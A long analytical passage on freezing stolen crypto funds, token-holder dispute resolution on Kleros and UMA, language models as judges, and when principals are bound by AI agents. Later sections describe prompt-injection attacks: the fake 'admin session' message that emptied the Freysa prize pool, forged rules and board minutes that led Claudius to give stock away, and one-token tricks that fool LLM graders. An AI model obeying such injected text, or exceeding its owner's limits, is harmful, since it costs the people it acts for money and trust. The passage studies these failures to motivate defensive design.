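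Courts could do more where somebody already held the money. In November the courts of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone issued a $6.5 billion freezing order against the unknown thieves. Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026) explains that the order also required 18 companies, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep the assets frozen and not to lend them, trade them or mix them with their own. The companies had wanted something like this, since they had quickly frozen assets on their own authority but would not return any without a judge's order. Presumably, returning money to the wrong person would cost them more than freezing it for a while. A hearing on 1 December was to consider Binance's claim to own the assets and whether to continue the injunction.

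The order did not name Tether, which was negotiating directly with Binance over about $1.5 billion. A court had also allowed the US Department of Justice to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the funds that Tether and Circle had frozen. Anyone with an unpaid judgment against North Korea could also try to claim these much larger sums using the argument from the Kelp case, and this time the attribution to North Korea comes from the American government.

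| Theft | Who acted first | How soon | Amount stopped | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetus, May 2025 | Sui's validators | Within hours | $162m of about $220m (74%) | Validators by vote, then Cetus |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | Arbitrum's council | After more than two days | $71m of $292m (24%) | ARB holders by vote, then a federal court |
| Binance, October 2026 | Token issuers | Within an hour | $2.85bn of $6.3bn (45%) | Issuers, ARB holders, and courts in two countries |

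These shares are well above the roughly 11% that victims of all hacks recovered in the first half of 2026. But freezing money is easier than returning it, and people remember the cases in which a freeze succeeded. Even 45% is far below the 95% needed, in the earlier example, to deter a thief whose government protects him.

Binance had finished covering its customers' losses by mid-November, out of its own money, so the customers did not have to wait for anyone to decide who owned what. Binance could afford this because it was very rich.

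### Writing the limits down

Capozzalo and Russo want councils to commit publicly to rules for freezing funds before the next theft. A council could act only on triggers that anyone can verify, token holders would have to ratify the freeze within a fixed time, and the money would go back automatically if they did not. These rules resemble those that American stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash, and they would answer most of the questions that Arbitrum's users asked in April.

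But their sample trigger is a bad one. They suggest freezing funds that published tracing methods attribute to a sanctioned entity. To freeze the Kelp money under that rule, the council would have had to find that it belonged to North Korea, which is what the judgment creditors need to prove. A trigger based on what happened to the victims would avoid this, because it would not depend on who the thief is. It might require that the robbed platform confirm the theft, that more than a stated sum be missing, and that the money be traceable to an address that has received little else.

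Arbitrum's council has frozen $71 million and $31 million, and nobody outside it knows whether it would do the same for $1 million or $50,000. A stated minimum of $10 million would be arbitrary and would disappoint many victims, but they would know whether their losses were large enough to qualify, and the council's members would find it harder to rescue friends.

Although Arbitrum needed a council that could act at once, Drift would have been safer if its council had been forced to wait. Letting a council act immediately only to stop things would meet both needs. For example, nine signatures might let it freeze an address for seven days, while any action that pays out money or loosens a limit would have to wait several days in public view. An attacker who tricked such a council could still disrupt the system by freezing honest users' addresses, but could not steal $285 million.

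Arbitrum's arrangement is a little like this, since the council freezes funds and the token holders release them. This separation is valuable: the council gains nothing from a freeze, and there is time to discover a mistake. But the council can still replace core contracts immediately, so it stays within this limit only by habit. Sui's two-transaction upgrade had the same weakness, because the validators who approved that narrow change could approve a broader one next time.

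Removing the general power would also make urgent fixes slower. In May the council fixed the flaw in Arbitrum's governance contracts in less than three days. No funds were at risk, but a dangerous flaw would need to be fixed just as quickly. Capozzalo and Russo would let some networks keep a council for emergencies and others do without one, provided that each tells its users plainly whether it has one. L2Beat, a site that tracks networks built on Ethereum, already grades them by stage, and a network at the last stage has no council with such a power. Capozzalo and Russo's proposal seems mostly right as policy, but it relies on customers understanding the disclosure, which is a lot to expect of someone who just wants to send money cheaply. Travers Smith suspects that many Arbitrum users did not know about the council's power until the council used it.

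Returning the money automatically when a freeze expires would be a strong protection for the innocent if councils mostly froze innocent people's money. But if nineteen in twenty frozen accounts belong to thieves, the rule releases money to nineteen thieves for every innocent owner. A vote can also fail because too few people bother to vote. The vote to return Arbitrum's share of the Binance money needed 150 million ARB in favor, and CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that it had 160.6 million on 2 December, two days before voting closed. If 7% of that support had not voted, an automatic return would have sent $31 million back to the hackers. It would be safer for the deadline to force the claimants into court, and to release the money only if none of them files a case.

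The frozen money also included about 74.6 million ARB, half the amount a proposal needs to pass the threshold. If the thieves had kept these tokens, they could have voted with them.

For an innocent owner, Arbitrum's present procedure is close to useless. Travers Smith warns that investigators may trace stolen assets to the wrong person's address. To get his money out, that person would need a formal proposal backed by at least one million ARB, worth about $155,000 in early November, and then the same 150 million votes as Binance. Binance estimates the whole process takes about 49 days. Unlike Binance, somebody with $5,000 in a frozen account cannot organize that, so a fair design would give him a cheap hearing before someone other than the council, and interest if he wins.

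Conflicts of interest are harder to remove, because the people who know most about an exploit have usually lost money in it. Five firms drafted the proposal for spending the frozen ether. They included Aave, Kelp and LayerZero, whose software Kelp had used and which was blaming Kelp for relying on one verifier. The firms were not neutral, but their proposal was public, and token holders without a stake in the losses could reject it. At Hyperliquid, by contrast, insiders made the final decision. Excluding interested voters, as the Sui Foundation did with its own stake, is an easy rule to adopt, and it should also apply to whoever holds the keys afterwards.

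Binance's proposal stops the transfer if a court forbids it. It also makes the party that asked for the reversal pay if the money turns out to belong to someone else, an idea worth copying. Three Binance companies promised to cover the Arbitrum Foundation, the developer Offchain Labs and the council's members, without limit, against claims arising from the release. The LME never had to pay for cancelling the nickel trades. But voters and council members who bear no risk themselves may stop examining requests closely, particularly those from rich claimants.

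### Did users leave?

If overrides destroy trust, people should move their money out of networks that use them. The evidence on this is poor.

Just after the freeze, Capozzalo and Russo reported that deposits at Aave had fallen by about $10 billion in the four days after the Kelp theft, while those at a rival lender, SparkLend, had grown by more than $1.4 billion. These figures don't show how users judged the freeze, which was made by Arbitrum, not Aave. Aave's customers had learned that the platform held perhaps $200 million of bad debt, and they would have withdrawn their deposits over that with or without the freeze.

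Token prices are even weaker evidence of whether people minded. Basis Desk's figures show that ARB fell 4.6% in the day to 2 November, three days after the second freeze, while ether fell only 0.4%. By 5 November both were dropping steeply, ARB by 8.6% in a day and ether by 7.8%. ARB's holders may have disliked the freeze, or they may have expected Binance to sell 74.6 million tokens when it got them back. Hyperliquid's token lost about a fifth of its value within a day of the JELLY settlement. In early December 2026 it was about $64, roughly four times its price before the affair, so if traders minded, most of them either got over it or stayed because they were making money there.

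A theft and the response to it usually happen close together, so their effects are hard to separate. The Kelp freeze is a partial exception, because it came more than two days after the theft. Someone with daily records could compare withdrawals from Arbitrum on 21 April with withdrawals from similar networks that had no part in the freeze. A better test would be a network that adopted or gave up an override power when no theft was under way. If users care about neutrality as much as the critics say, they should be willing to pay a little more to trade on a network that has given up the power.

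## Whether disputes over outputs can be settled by algorithm

The innocent owner of a frozen account and a passenger wrongly denied $200 under an insurance contract both need a hearing that costs less than the amount at stake. Ordinary courts are too expensive for that. The blockchain systems Kleros and UMA send disputes to anonymous voters and pay the voters by formula. People who agree in advance to accept the vote are binding themselves to a second program in case the first goes wrong.

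### A jury paid to agree

In *Kleros Long Paper*, Lesaege, George and Ast (2020) explain their system with an example of a small dispute. Alice, in France, hires Bob, in Guatemala, to build a website for a couple of hundred dollars. She puts his fee in a smart contract that names Kleros as the judge of any dispute. She then decides the site is not good enough to pay for.

People who want to serve as jurors have already staked Kleros's token, PNK, by locking some up as a deposit. A program draws jurors at random, and someone who has staked twice as much is twice as likely to be drawn, so nobody gains by splitting her tokens among false identities. The jurors read the evidence and choose from a preset list, such as refunding Alice, paying Bob or giving him another week. Each juror first submits a scrambled version of her vote and reveals it only after voting closes, which makes it hard for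 jurors to copy each other. The contract then moves the money.

Jurors who voted for the losing side forfeit a deposit, and those who voted for the winner share the forfeited deposits and the fees. In an example from Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox The Rawlsian Veil of Ignorance and Blockchain Arbitration* (2023), jurors A, B and E vote for one party and C and D for the other. With a fee of $10 and a deposit of $15 per juror, C and D each lose $15, and the other three each make $26.67.

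Kleros uses an idea from Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Jurors who can't trust what other jurors tell them also need an obvious answer to converge on, and Kleros's designers expect it to be the honest one.

The deposit is meant to make jurors read the file. Suppose reading it takes $4 worth of effort, careful jurors pick the eventual winner 90% of the time, and a juror who tosses a coin picks it half the time. On a jury of three whose other members are careful, a careful juror would make $5.99 on average without deposits and a coin-tosser $5.55, so jurors would have little reason to read the file. With a $15 deposit, the careful juror still makes about $6, but the coin-tosser loses about $1.

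A party who dislikes the result can appeal to a new jury with twice as many members plus one, so juries grow from three to seven, then 15, then 31. The result of the last appeal determines which jurors are paid in every round, which gives the first jurors a reason to consider what a larger jury would decide. But the third appeal would cost $310 in fees, more than the price of Alice's website. Kleros lets outsiders pay a party's appeal fees in return for a share of the other side's stake if that party wins. This helps a party with an obviously good case, but Lesaege and colleagues concede that outsiders may not fund a close one, because the funders on both sides together lose whatever the jurors are paid.

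### The bribe that costs nothing

Paying people to match the majority has a weakness, which the researcher Andrew Miller discovered and *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a flight was late, and each gets $10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $11 to anyone who votes falsely and ends up in the minority.

| | You vote truthfully | You vote falsely |
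|---|---|---|
| Most others vote truthfully | $10 | $11, from the briber |
| Most others vote falsely | $0 | $10 |

Voting falsely pays more whatever the others do, so a voter who cares only about money will do it even if she is sure the briber will fail. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins, nobody is in the minority, and the briber pays nothing. He still has to convince the voters that he could pay. At most 50 of them can be in the minority, so he could lock $550 in a smart contract and get it all back afterwards. The contract's finality makes his promise credible, just as it would an insurer's.

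The attack fails if enough voters refuse on principle. If 51 people vote truthfully, the briber owes up to $550 and gets nothing. Designers would rather not depend on voters' principles, and they have suggested several other defenses.

The simplest defence against bribery is a deposit. If voters in the minority lose $15, the briber has to promise more than $25 to make false voting pay, and must show that he has at least $1,250. That keeps out poor bribers, but a rich one still gets his money back.

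Appeals offer more protection against bribery. Suppose a briber has corrupted six of the seven jurors in a Kleros case, and a later jury overturns their ruling. The one honest juror collects all seven fees and the six lost deposits, or $160. To make a false vote more profitable even then, the briber would have had to promise each juror more than $175 and be ready to pay all seven. He would then have to do the same with 15 jurors on appeal, and so on for each further appeal. Lesaege and colleagues also mention a response in which jurors accept the bribe only some of the time, so that the correct ruling still wins and the briber has to pay. Buterin doubted that this would hold, because each voter would do better by taking the bribe every time.

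The last resort is to abandon the captured system. If an attacker gained control of half the PNK, honest users could copy Kleros to a new version and leave him with tokens that nobody wants. UMA relies on a similar threat, that its token would lose value if people stopped trusting its answers. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that even the plain scheme may resist bribery to some extent, but accepts that such a token is probably a better defense. This defense works only if the attacker would lose more on his tokens than he could gain from a false answer.

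### How Polymarket settles a bet

UMA settles bets on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. Users buy shares in possible outcomes of an event, and a share pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise. Eisenberg and others exploited oracles that reported prices, but UMA has to interpret English sentences.

UMA's oracle holds a vote only if answers to a question are challenged twice. A proposer submits an answer with a bond, typically $750, and loses the bond if the answer turns out to be wrong. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the challenge period as two hours to two days. If nobody objects in that time, the answer stands. The first challenge resets the question, and someone proposes an answer again. After a second challenge, holders of UMA's token vote in proportion to the tokens they have staked. The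 vote takes two to four days, and people who vote against the result lose part of their stake.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the challenges they examined arose only because someone had proposed an answer too early. The method is therefore cheap and uncontroversial for nearly all bets, but a few of the disputed bets have been very large.

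### The minerals deal and the suit

In March 2025, people had traded about $7 million on Polymarket on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Somebody proposed settling the bet as "Yes" when no agreement existed. Others challenged this, but holders of UMA tokens voted for "Yes". One of the five largest stakers, with about 1.3 million tokens, had voted for it. Polymarket admitted that the bet had settled too soon and against its users' expectations, but said that this was not a market failure and refused refunds. The two countries signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the bet's deadline.

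A false answer can be very profitable because shares in the wrong outcome are nearly worthless once the truth is clear. Someone could buy a million of them at two cents each for $20,000, swing the vote, and collect $1 million. If he also owns $2 million of UMA tokens and the scandal cuts their price by 10%, he loses $200,000 but comes out $780,000 ahead. Liu and colleagues point out that the fall in the token's price is unrelated to what an attacker can gain from a particular bet. The fall also doesn't compensate the people he cheated.

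The other famous dispute was over a bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Someone proposed "Yes", and others challenged it. According to PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response*, token holders voted three times, each time with between 92% and 95% of the voting power against "Yes". The bet settled as "No" on 8 July after $242 million of trading. People who had bought "Yes" lost their money and seem to have received no refund.

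Traders accused large token holders of manipulation here too, but the case is weaker than in March. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Voters may have honestly followed that precedent, or they may have used it to guess how others would vote. Even with a 93% majority, we can't know which, because the system rewards voters for agreeing, whatever their reasons.

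A few wallets also control most UMA votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how such markets work, found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 over 65%, enough to pass a vote. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to having such a stake and said that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout has a point about expertise, since people who follow a bet closely usually have money in it, but courts use expert witnesses without letting them bet on the verdict.

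### What changed by 2026

In August 2025 UMA limited who could propose answers on Polymarket to a list of approved addresses, initially 37, according to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025). Anyone can still challenge an answer, as The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* explains. The change addressed careless early proposals, which had cost proposers their bonds and delayed payouts by up to four days. It did not change the final vote, where the minerals bet had gone wrong.

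The number of disputes kept rising as the platform grew. Chepkova reports more than 1,150 by mid-May 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that the bet stalled in June because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". In July a lawsuit alleged that the whole process is open to manipulation, as Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*. Polymarket may issue its own token to replace UMA's vote, but in December its users were still challenging answers and sending bets to a final review.

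Polymarket can also prevent some disputes by clarifying the rules of a bet after trading has begun. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of which came before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifying the rules at that stage is better than changing them during a dispute, but people already hold shares, and whoever writes the clarification can decide who wins without interfering in the vote.

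Liu and colleagues propose a more thorough repair. For each disputed bet, voters would stake enough to cover whatever an attacker could gain, and anyone who thought the vote was wrong could post a bond and take it to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agreed, the voters responsible would lose their stake to the users they had harmed. Simulations on past Polymarket bets suggest that this is affordable. Under the middle assumption about voters' costs, a reward of $120 or less was enough for 99% of the bets that the system accepted. The arithmetic is convincing, but the design still needs a conventional judge above the algorithm, because voters lose their stake only if somebody outside the vote can say that the majority was wrong.

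### Language models as judges

A language model can't own shares in the outcome, and it costs almost nothing to run. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket disputes already settled through UMA. Each model could search the web and judged each dispute three times, and the majority answer was taken as its decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official result in 89.6% of cases, while the weakest model agreed in 71.4%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of cases.

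This is encouraging evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy. The benchmark was UMA's rulings, so a model would have gained a point by deciding, as UMA did, that Ukraine had agreed to the minerals deal. The researchers also told the models to ignore anything published after the vote, but a web search could still have turned up the result. A better test would compare both the models' and the token holders' decisions with those of people who had no stake in the disputes.

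Models are less consistent on hard legal questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) repeatedly gave leading models the same 500 questions from real court cases, with randomness set as low as possible. The models' answers sometimes favored one party and sometimes the other on identical text. Those models are now old, and parties could reduce the problem by agreeing to use the majority answer from several runs.

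A perfectly consistent AI judge creates a different problem, because a party can test its arguments in advance. Suppose a weak case wins with only one wording in twenty. A party who can run the same model privately and tries 100 wordings has a 99% chance of finding one that works. Human judges respond to wording too, but a party can't secretly try a hundred versions on the same judge. The parties could agree on a list of models and draw one at random after both have filed, as Kleros does with jurors.

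Some tricks for fooling a model need no rehearsal. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that models grading answers to reasoning problems often accepted a reply that contained only a colon, or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Grading is simpler than judging a dispute, and developers can train models against known tricks. But a litigant needs only one trick that the developers missed, and if a platform sends thousands of disputes to one model, the same trick would work in all of them.

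The best-known AI arbitrator in use drafts decisions for a human arbitrator to review, change if necessary and sign. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, launched it in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. Before drafting a decision, the system summarizes their claims, lets them check the summary and evaluates the evidence.

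The value of the arbitrator's signature depends on how carefully she reads the draft. If she spends twenty minutes on one that looks competent, she may approve mistakes she would never have made herself. The association could measure this by putting deliberate errors in some practice drafts and counting how many its arbitrators catch. If arbitrators review the drafts carefully, this is probably the most sensible of these arrangements for a medium-sized dispute, because it saves most of the work and keeps someone accountable for the result.

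### When a court will enforce the result

If a smart contract holds the disputed money, the winner doesn't need a court to collect it, because the contract pays Bob or refunds Alice as soon as the jurors have voted. Courts become involved when the money is held elsewhere, or when the loser sues to get it back.

The great advantage of an arbitrator's decision, called an award, is that courts in more than 170 jurisdictions enforce awards made abroad under the New York Convention of 1958. They can refuse only on limited grounds, for example that the parties never validly agreed to arbitrate, that one of them had no chance to present its case, that the procedure was not the one they had agreed on, or that enforcement would violate public policy. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on consent. Two companies that knowingly chose a jury of token holders have little basis for objecting to it, while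 a consumer who clicked through terms she never saw has a better argument.

A vote by token holders may not be an arbitral award. In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, Hochgürtel (2026) argues that arbitrators try to find the right answer and give reasons for it, while voters on Kleros and UMA try to predict how others will vote. She adds that people rarely dispute questions with obvious answers, so voters may have no obvious answer to converge on. If most voters share a prejudice, the system pays the rest to go along with it. Kleros replied to similar criticism in Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, saying that its jurors weigh evidence and apply rules much as judges do.

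Hochgürtel's conclusion is probably right, but there is a stronger reason for it than the voters' motive, which is that arbitrators must not have a financial interest in who wins. A Kleros juror who has voted for Alice makes money only if Alice ultimately wins, and a UMA voter may have bet on the answer. The voters' motive is a weaker reason because human arbitrators who hope for more work also consider how others will view their decisions. The lack of written reasons is a weak objection too, since many laws let the parties do without them. If a court doesn't treat the vote as an award, it might still enforce it as an ordinary contract term, but the winner would then have to sue for breach and couldn't use the Convention's simpler enforcement procedure.

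A landlord in Mexico got around the problem with a lease that provided for a human arbitrator, who was to put the dispute to Kleros and base his award on its jurors' vote. The landlord complained of unpaid rent, the jurors sided with him, and the arbitrator issued an award to that effect in 2020. A court in Jalisco enforced it the following year. Because the court had an award signed by a named arbitrator, the case doesn't establish that the jurors' vote alone would have been enough. It also didn't test the Convention, because the award was Mexican.

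The American Arbitration Association's system takes the same precaution, which some places require. In French domestic arbitration, for instance, only a human can be an arbitrator. But a signature won't always be enough if the person who signed left the reasoning to a machine without telling anyone.

In April 2025, after losing an arbitration against the games company Valve, John LaPaglia alleged in a federal court in California that the arbitrator had let ChatGPT write the decision. He cited claims in the award that were untrue or not in evidence, and the arbitrator's remark that he had used ChatGPT to write an unrelated article. He also cited ChatGPT's assessment that one passage looked machine-written, which is weak evidence because models are unreliable at recognizing such text.

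American courts don't overturn arbitration awards just because they contain mistakes, but they can if an arbitrator exceeded his powers. LaPaglia argued that this had happened because the parties had agreed to a human's judgment and had not received it. On that argument, an AI-written draft could be acceptable if both sides had chosen an AI system, but a ground for cancelling the award if they had not. Arbitrators who use AI openly could protect their awards by keeping the AI's draft and a record of their changes, which would give a court much better evidence than guesses about writing style.

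## When to be bound by an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can act for someone by sending messages, placing orders or making payments. A person who lets an agent shop or negotiate for her accepts its decisions before she knows what they will be, as an insurer does when it lets a smart contract settle claims. But being bound by an agent is riskier than being bound by fixed code.

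People other than its owner can persuade an AI agent, whereas no passenger can argue with a smart contract that pays out when a trip is delayed by two hours. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and strangers' messages as text, and a well-written message can get it to disregard the instructions.

The owner of an AI agent also can't predict all its choices by inspecting it. Anyone who studied The DAO's code closely enough could have found the flaw, but nobody can list every message that would fool a language model. The owner has to test the agent and count its failures. Even if it passes 300 tests in a row, the owner can only be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time in situations like those tested.

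The same flaw can also appear in many copies of an agent. This happens with ordinary code too, as it did with Parity wallets, but thousands of unrelated people and firms may rely on the same language model, and a message that fools one copy will probably fool others. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that firms can use agents to bargain with suppliers they could not afford to negotiate with one by one, so both the gains and the systematic errors spread across many deals.

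### Who is bound when an agent agrees

By default, the law binds the principal. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every US state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under section 14 of the act, reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters had in mind a carmaker's computer ordering parts from a supplier's computer. They regarded such a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience, and expected courts to adapt the act's definition of an electronic agent.

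Section 10 of the Act deals with errors, and it protects people who make their own mistakes much more than people whose agents make them. If Alice types 100 instead of 10 while ordering from a shop's program, she can cancel if the program gave her no chance to catch the slip. She must report it promptly, follow the shop's instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The shop can prevent such cancellations by adding a confirmation page. If Alice's own agent orders 100 by mistake, she has no such right, because the rule covers only errors that an individual makes. She must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Firms can get more protection by agreeing on a procedure for detecting errors. If one firm follows it and the other doesn't, the first can cancel an order whose error the procedure would have caught.

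UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. An optional article bars the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This test is easier to satisfy than the common-law test in *Quoine*, which required actual knowledge. According to UNCITRAL's accompanying guide, the article covers outside interference as well as programming errors, and does not affect trading platforms' rules for reversing erroneous trades.

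A customer who talks a shop's agent into giving away stock surely knows that the owner did not expect this. The other condition is harder for the owner to meet, because once it is common knowledge that strangers can talk agents into things, an owner who lets strangers talk to one can reasonably expect that some will succeed. The article therefore gives less protection to owners who ignore this weakness as it becomes better known.

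The best-known ruling concerns an honest customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after the journey. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was part of the website, and saw no reason why customers should check one page against another.

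Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision is also narrower than people often suppose, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had carelessly given false information and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, not that the chatbot had changed the airline's contract. Someone who tricks a chatbot into making a promise would struggle to show reasonable reliance.

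More recent law has moved in the same direction. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. In Europe, the European Law Institute (ELI) adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which firms could put in their own contracts. Neither the rules nor the terms have the force of law.

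A principal who uses an AI agent should therefore assume that its agreements with honest counterparties will bind her. She can still choose how much the agent may agree to without her review.

### A rule for when to review

Let *L* be the amount at stake, *p* the chance that error or manipulation loses it, *k* the share of a loss that the principal can recover, and *s* what she saves by not reviewing. She should bind herself in advance if

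*s* > (1 − *k*)*pL*.

| | Household purchase | Business contract |
|---|---|---|
| Amount at stake | $50 | $50,000 |
| Saving from not reviewing | $1 | $100 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Recoverable share | 80% | 20% |
| Expected loss after recovery | $0.10 | $400 |
| Decision | Bind | Review |
| Largest amount worth leaving unreviewed | $500 | $12,500 |

The amount at stake is everything the agent can commit the principal to, which may be far more than the first payment. An agent that signs up for a $50 monthly service with a three-year minimum term has committed the principal to $1,800. At the household failure and recovery rates, the expected loss is $3.60, so the principal should review the contract before the agent signs.

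The rule also assumes that a reviewer catches every failure. If she catches only a quarter of them, reviewing the $50,000 contract prevents $100 of expected loss, which is no more than the review costs. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that people sometimes tune out when an agent keeps asking for approval. A person who clicks "approve" forty times a day without reading is bound by the agent in practice, and she still spends time clicking. Anthropic's coding tool addresses this by showing the whole plan at the start, so that the user can edit and approve it once. For purchases, a principal could similarly approve a shopping list and a budget, then review only what falls outside them.

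Sometimes a firm would make no deal at all without an unreviewed agent. If it would never have paid anyone to bargain with a small supplier, the saving *s* includes the whole profit from that bargain, and binding makes sense even at a much higher failure rate.

### Attackers choose their targets

A constant failure rate suits honest mistakes, but attackers target larger sums. As an illustration, the failure rate could be 1% plus one percentage point for every $10,000 that an attacker could take and keep. He could gain only $10 from the $50 purchase, so its failure rate stays at about 1%. He could gain $40,000 from the $50,000 contract, which raises the failure rate to 5% and the expected loss from $400 to $2,000. The largest business contract worth leaving unreviewed falls from $12,500 to about $7,700.

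Recovery now reduces the expected loss in two ways, by returning money and by making the attack less attractive. If the firm could recover 80% of a loss on the contract instead of 20%, the attacker's prize would fall to $10,000 and the failure rate to 2%. The expected loss would fall by 90%, to $200, while the unrecoverable amount would fall by only 75%.

Small purchases are riskier when many buyers rely on copies of one agent. Suppose 10,000 people use the same agent for the same $50 purchase, and a single message works on every copy. The attacker can now gain $100,000 instead of $10. The failure rate rises to 11%, so each buyer's expected loss is $1.10, which is more than the $1 she saves by not reviewing. If she were the only user, she would be right to bind herself.

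It would be wasteful for all 10,000 to start checking. The company that runs the agent can see that thousands of copies have suddenly begun to pay the same unfamiliar seller, and it can stop them all at once, which is a good reason to make it bear some of the loss. UNCITRAL's model law leaves a principal free to claim against the firm that supplied the system, but whether she wins depends on their contract and on national law.

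### An agent told never to pay

On 22 November 2024 a group of developers released Freysa, an agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to hand it over. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever persuaded it to transfer the money could keep it. 195 people sent 482 messages, and the fee rose to $444.36 (Willison, *0xfreysa/agent*, 2024). The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) valued the prize at about $47,000.

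According to PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*, the winning message first announced a new "admin session" that replaced the earlier rules. It then redefined the transfer function as one for receiving money rather than sending it, and finally offered a $100 contribution. Freysa called the function to accept the contribution, which sent the player the entire pot of 13.19 ether.

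Freysa failed once in 482 messages, a rate of 0.2%, which is well below the 1% in the examples, but an attacker can keep trying. If each message had a 1 in 482 chance of working, there was a 63% chance that at least one of 482 would work. Even at the final price, another attempt was worth paying for if it had about a 1% chance of success. Freysa's instructions and source code were also public, so players could practise on their own copies, as a litigant might against an AI judge. Finding a message that worked therefore probably took more attempts than the 482 that were paid for.

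The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) lists the transfer as an incident of harm to property. That is a strange description of a contest whose organizers had invited people to win the money, but the same method would have worked just as well on an agent guarding someone's savings. Freysa's program allowed it to transfer the prize pool and relied on written instructions to prevent it from doing so. A limit in the payment code would have blocked the transfer however persuasive the message was.

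### The shop that gave away its stock

A year later, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* did much the same thing to an agent that ran a vending machine. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had installed the machine in the newsroom in mid-November 2025, and the agent, called Claudius, set prices and ordered stock. According to Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, republished by To Vima, nearly 70 of her colleagues took part. One spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging. Claudius cut all its prices to zero, and bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

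Anthropic then supplied a newer model and a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. The agents charged for goods until a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority. Both agents accepted the minutes and made everything free again.

*Project Vend* (2025) reports figures for the same arrangement in Anthropic's offices. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots. If an agent fails 1% of the time and an independent reviewer misses one failure in ten, failures get through in only 0.1% of cases, but the rate stays close to 1% if the same trick fools both.

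Forcing Claudius to follow procedures worked better than giving it a boss. It had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and it could collect payment before ordering. It had no access to a payment system, so a person checked every purchase. The shop made money in most weeks towards the end, although Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of trying to cheat it.

These losses were small because the experimenters kept the stakes small. Agents that hold cryptocurrency have lost more. In March 2025 someone got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, and used it to make the agent send away about 55 ether, then worth roughly $106,000. The attacker did not need to trick the language model, so making it harder to trick would not have helped, but a daily limit on transfers from the wallet would have.

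### Bad bargains that nobody notices

The rule counts failures that a reviewer could catch. Trading experiments suggest that agents also lose money in ways a principal would not notice even if she looked.

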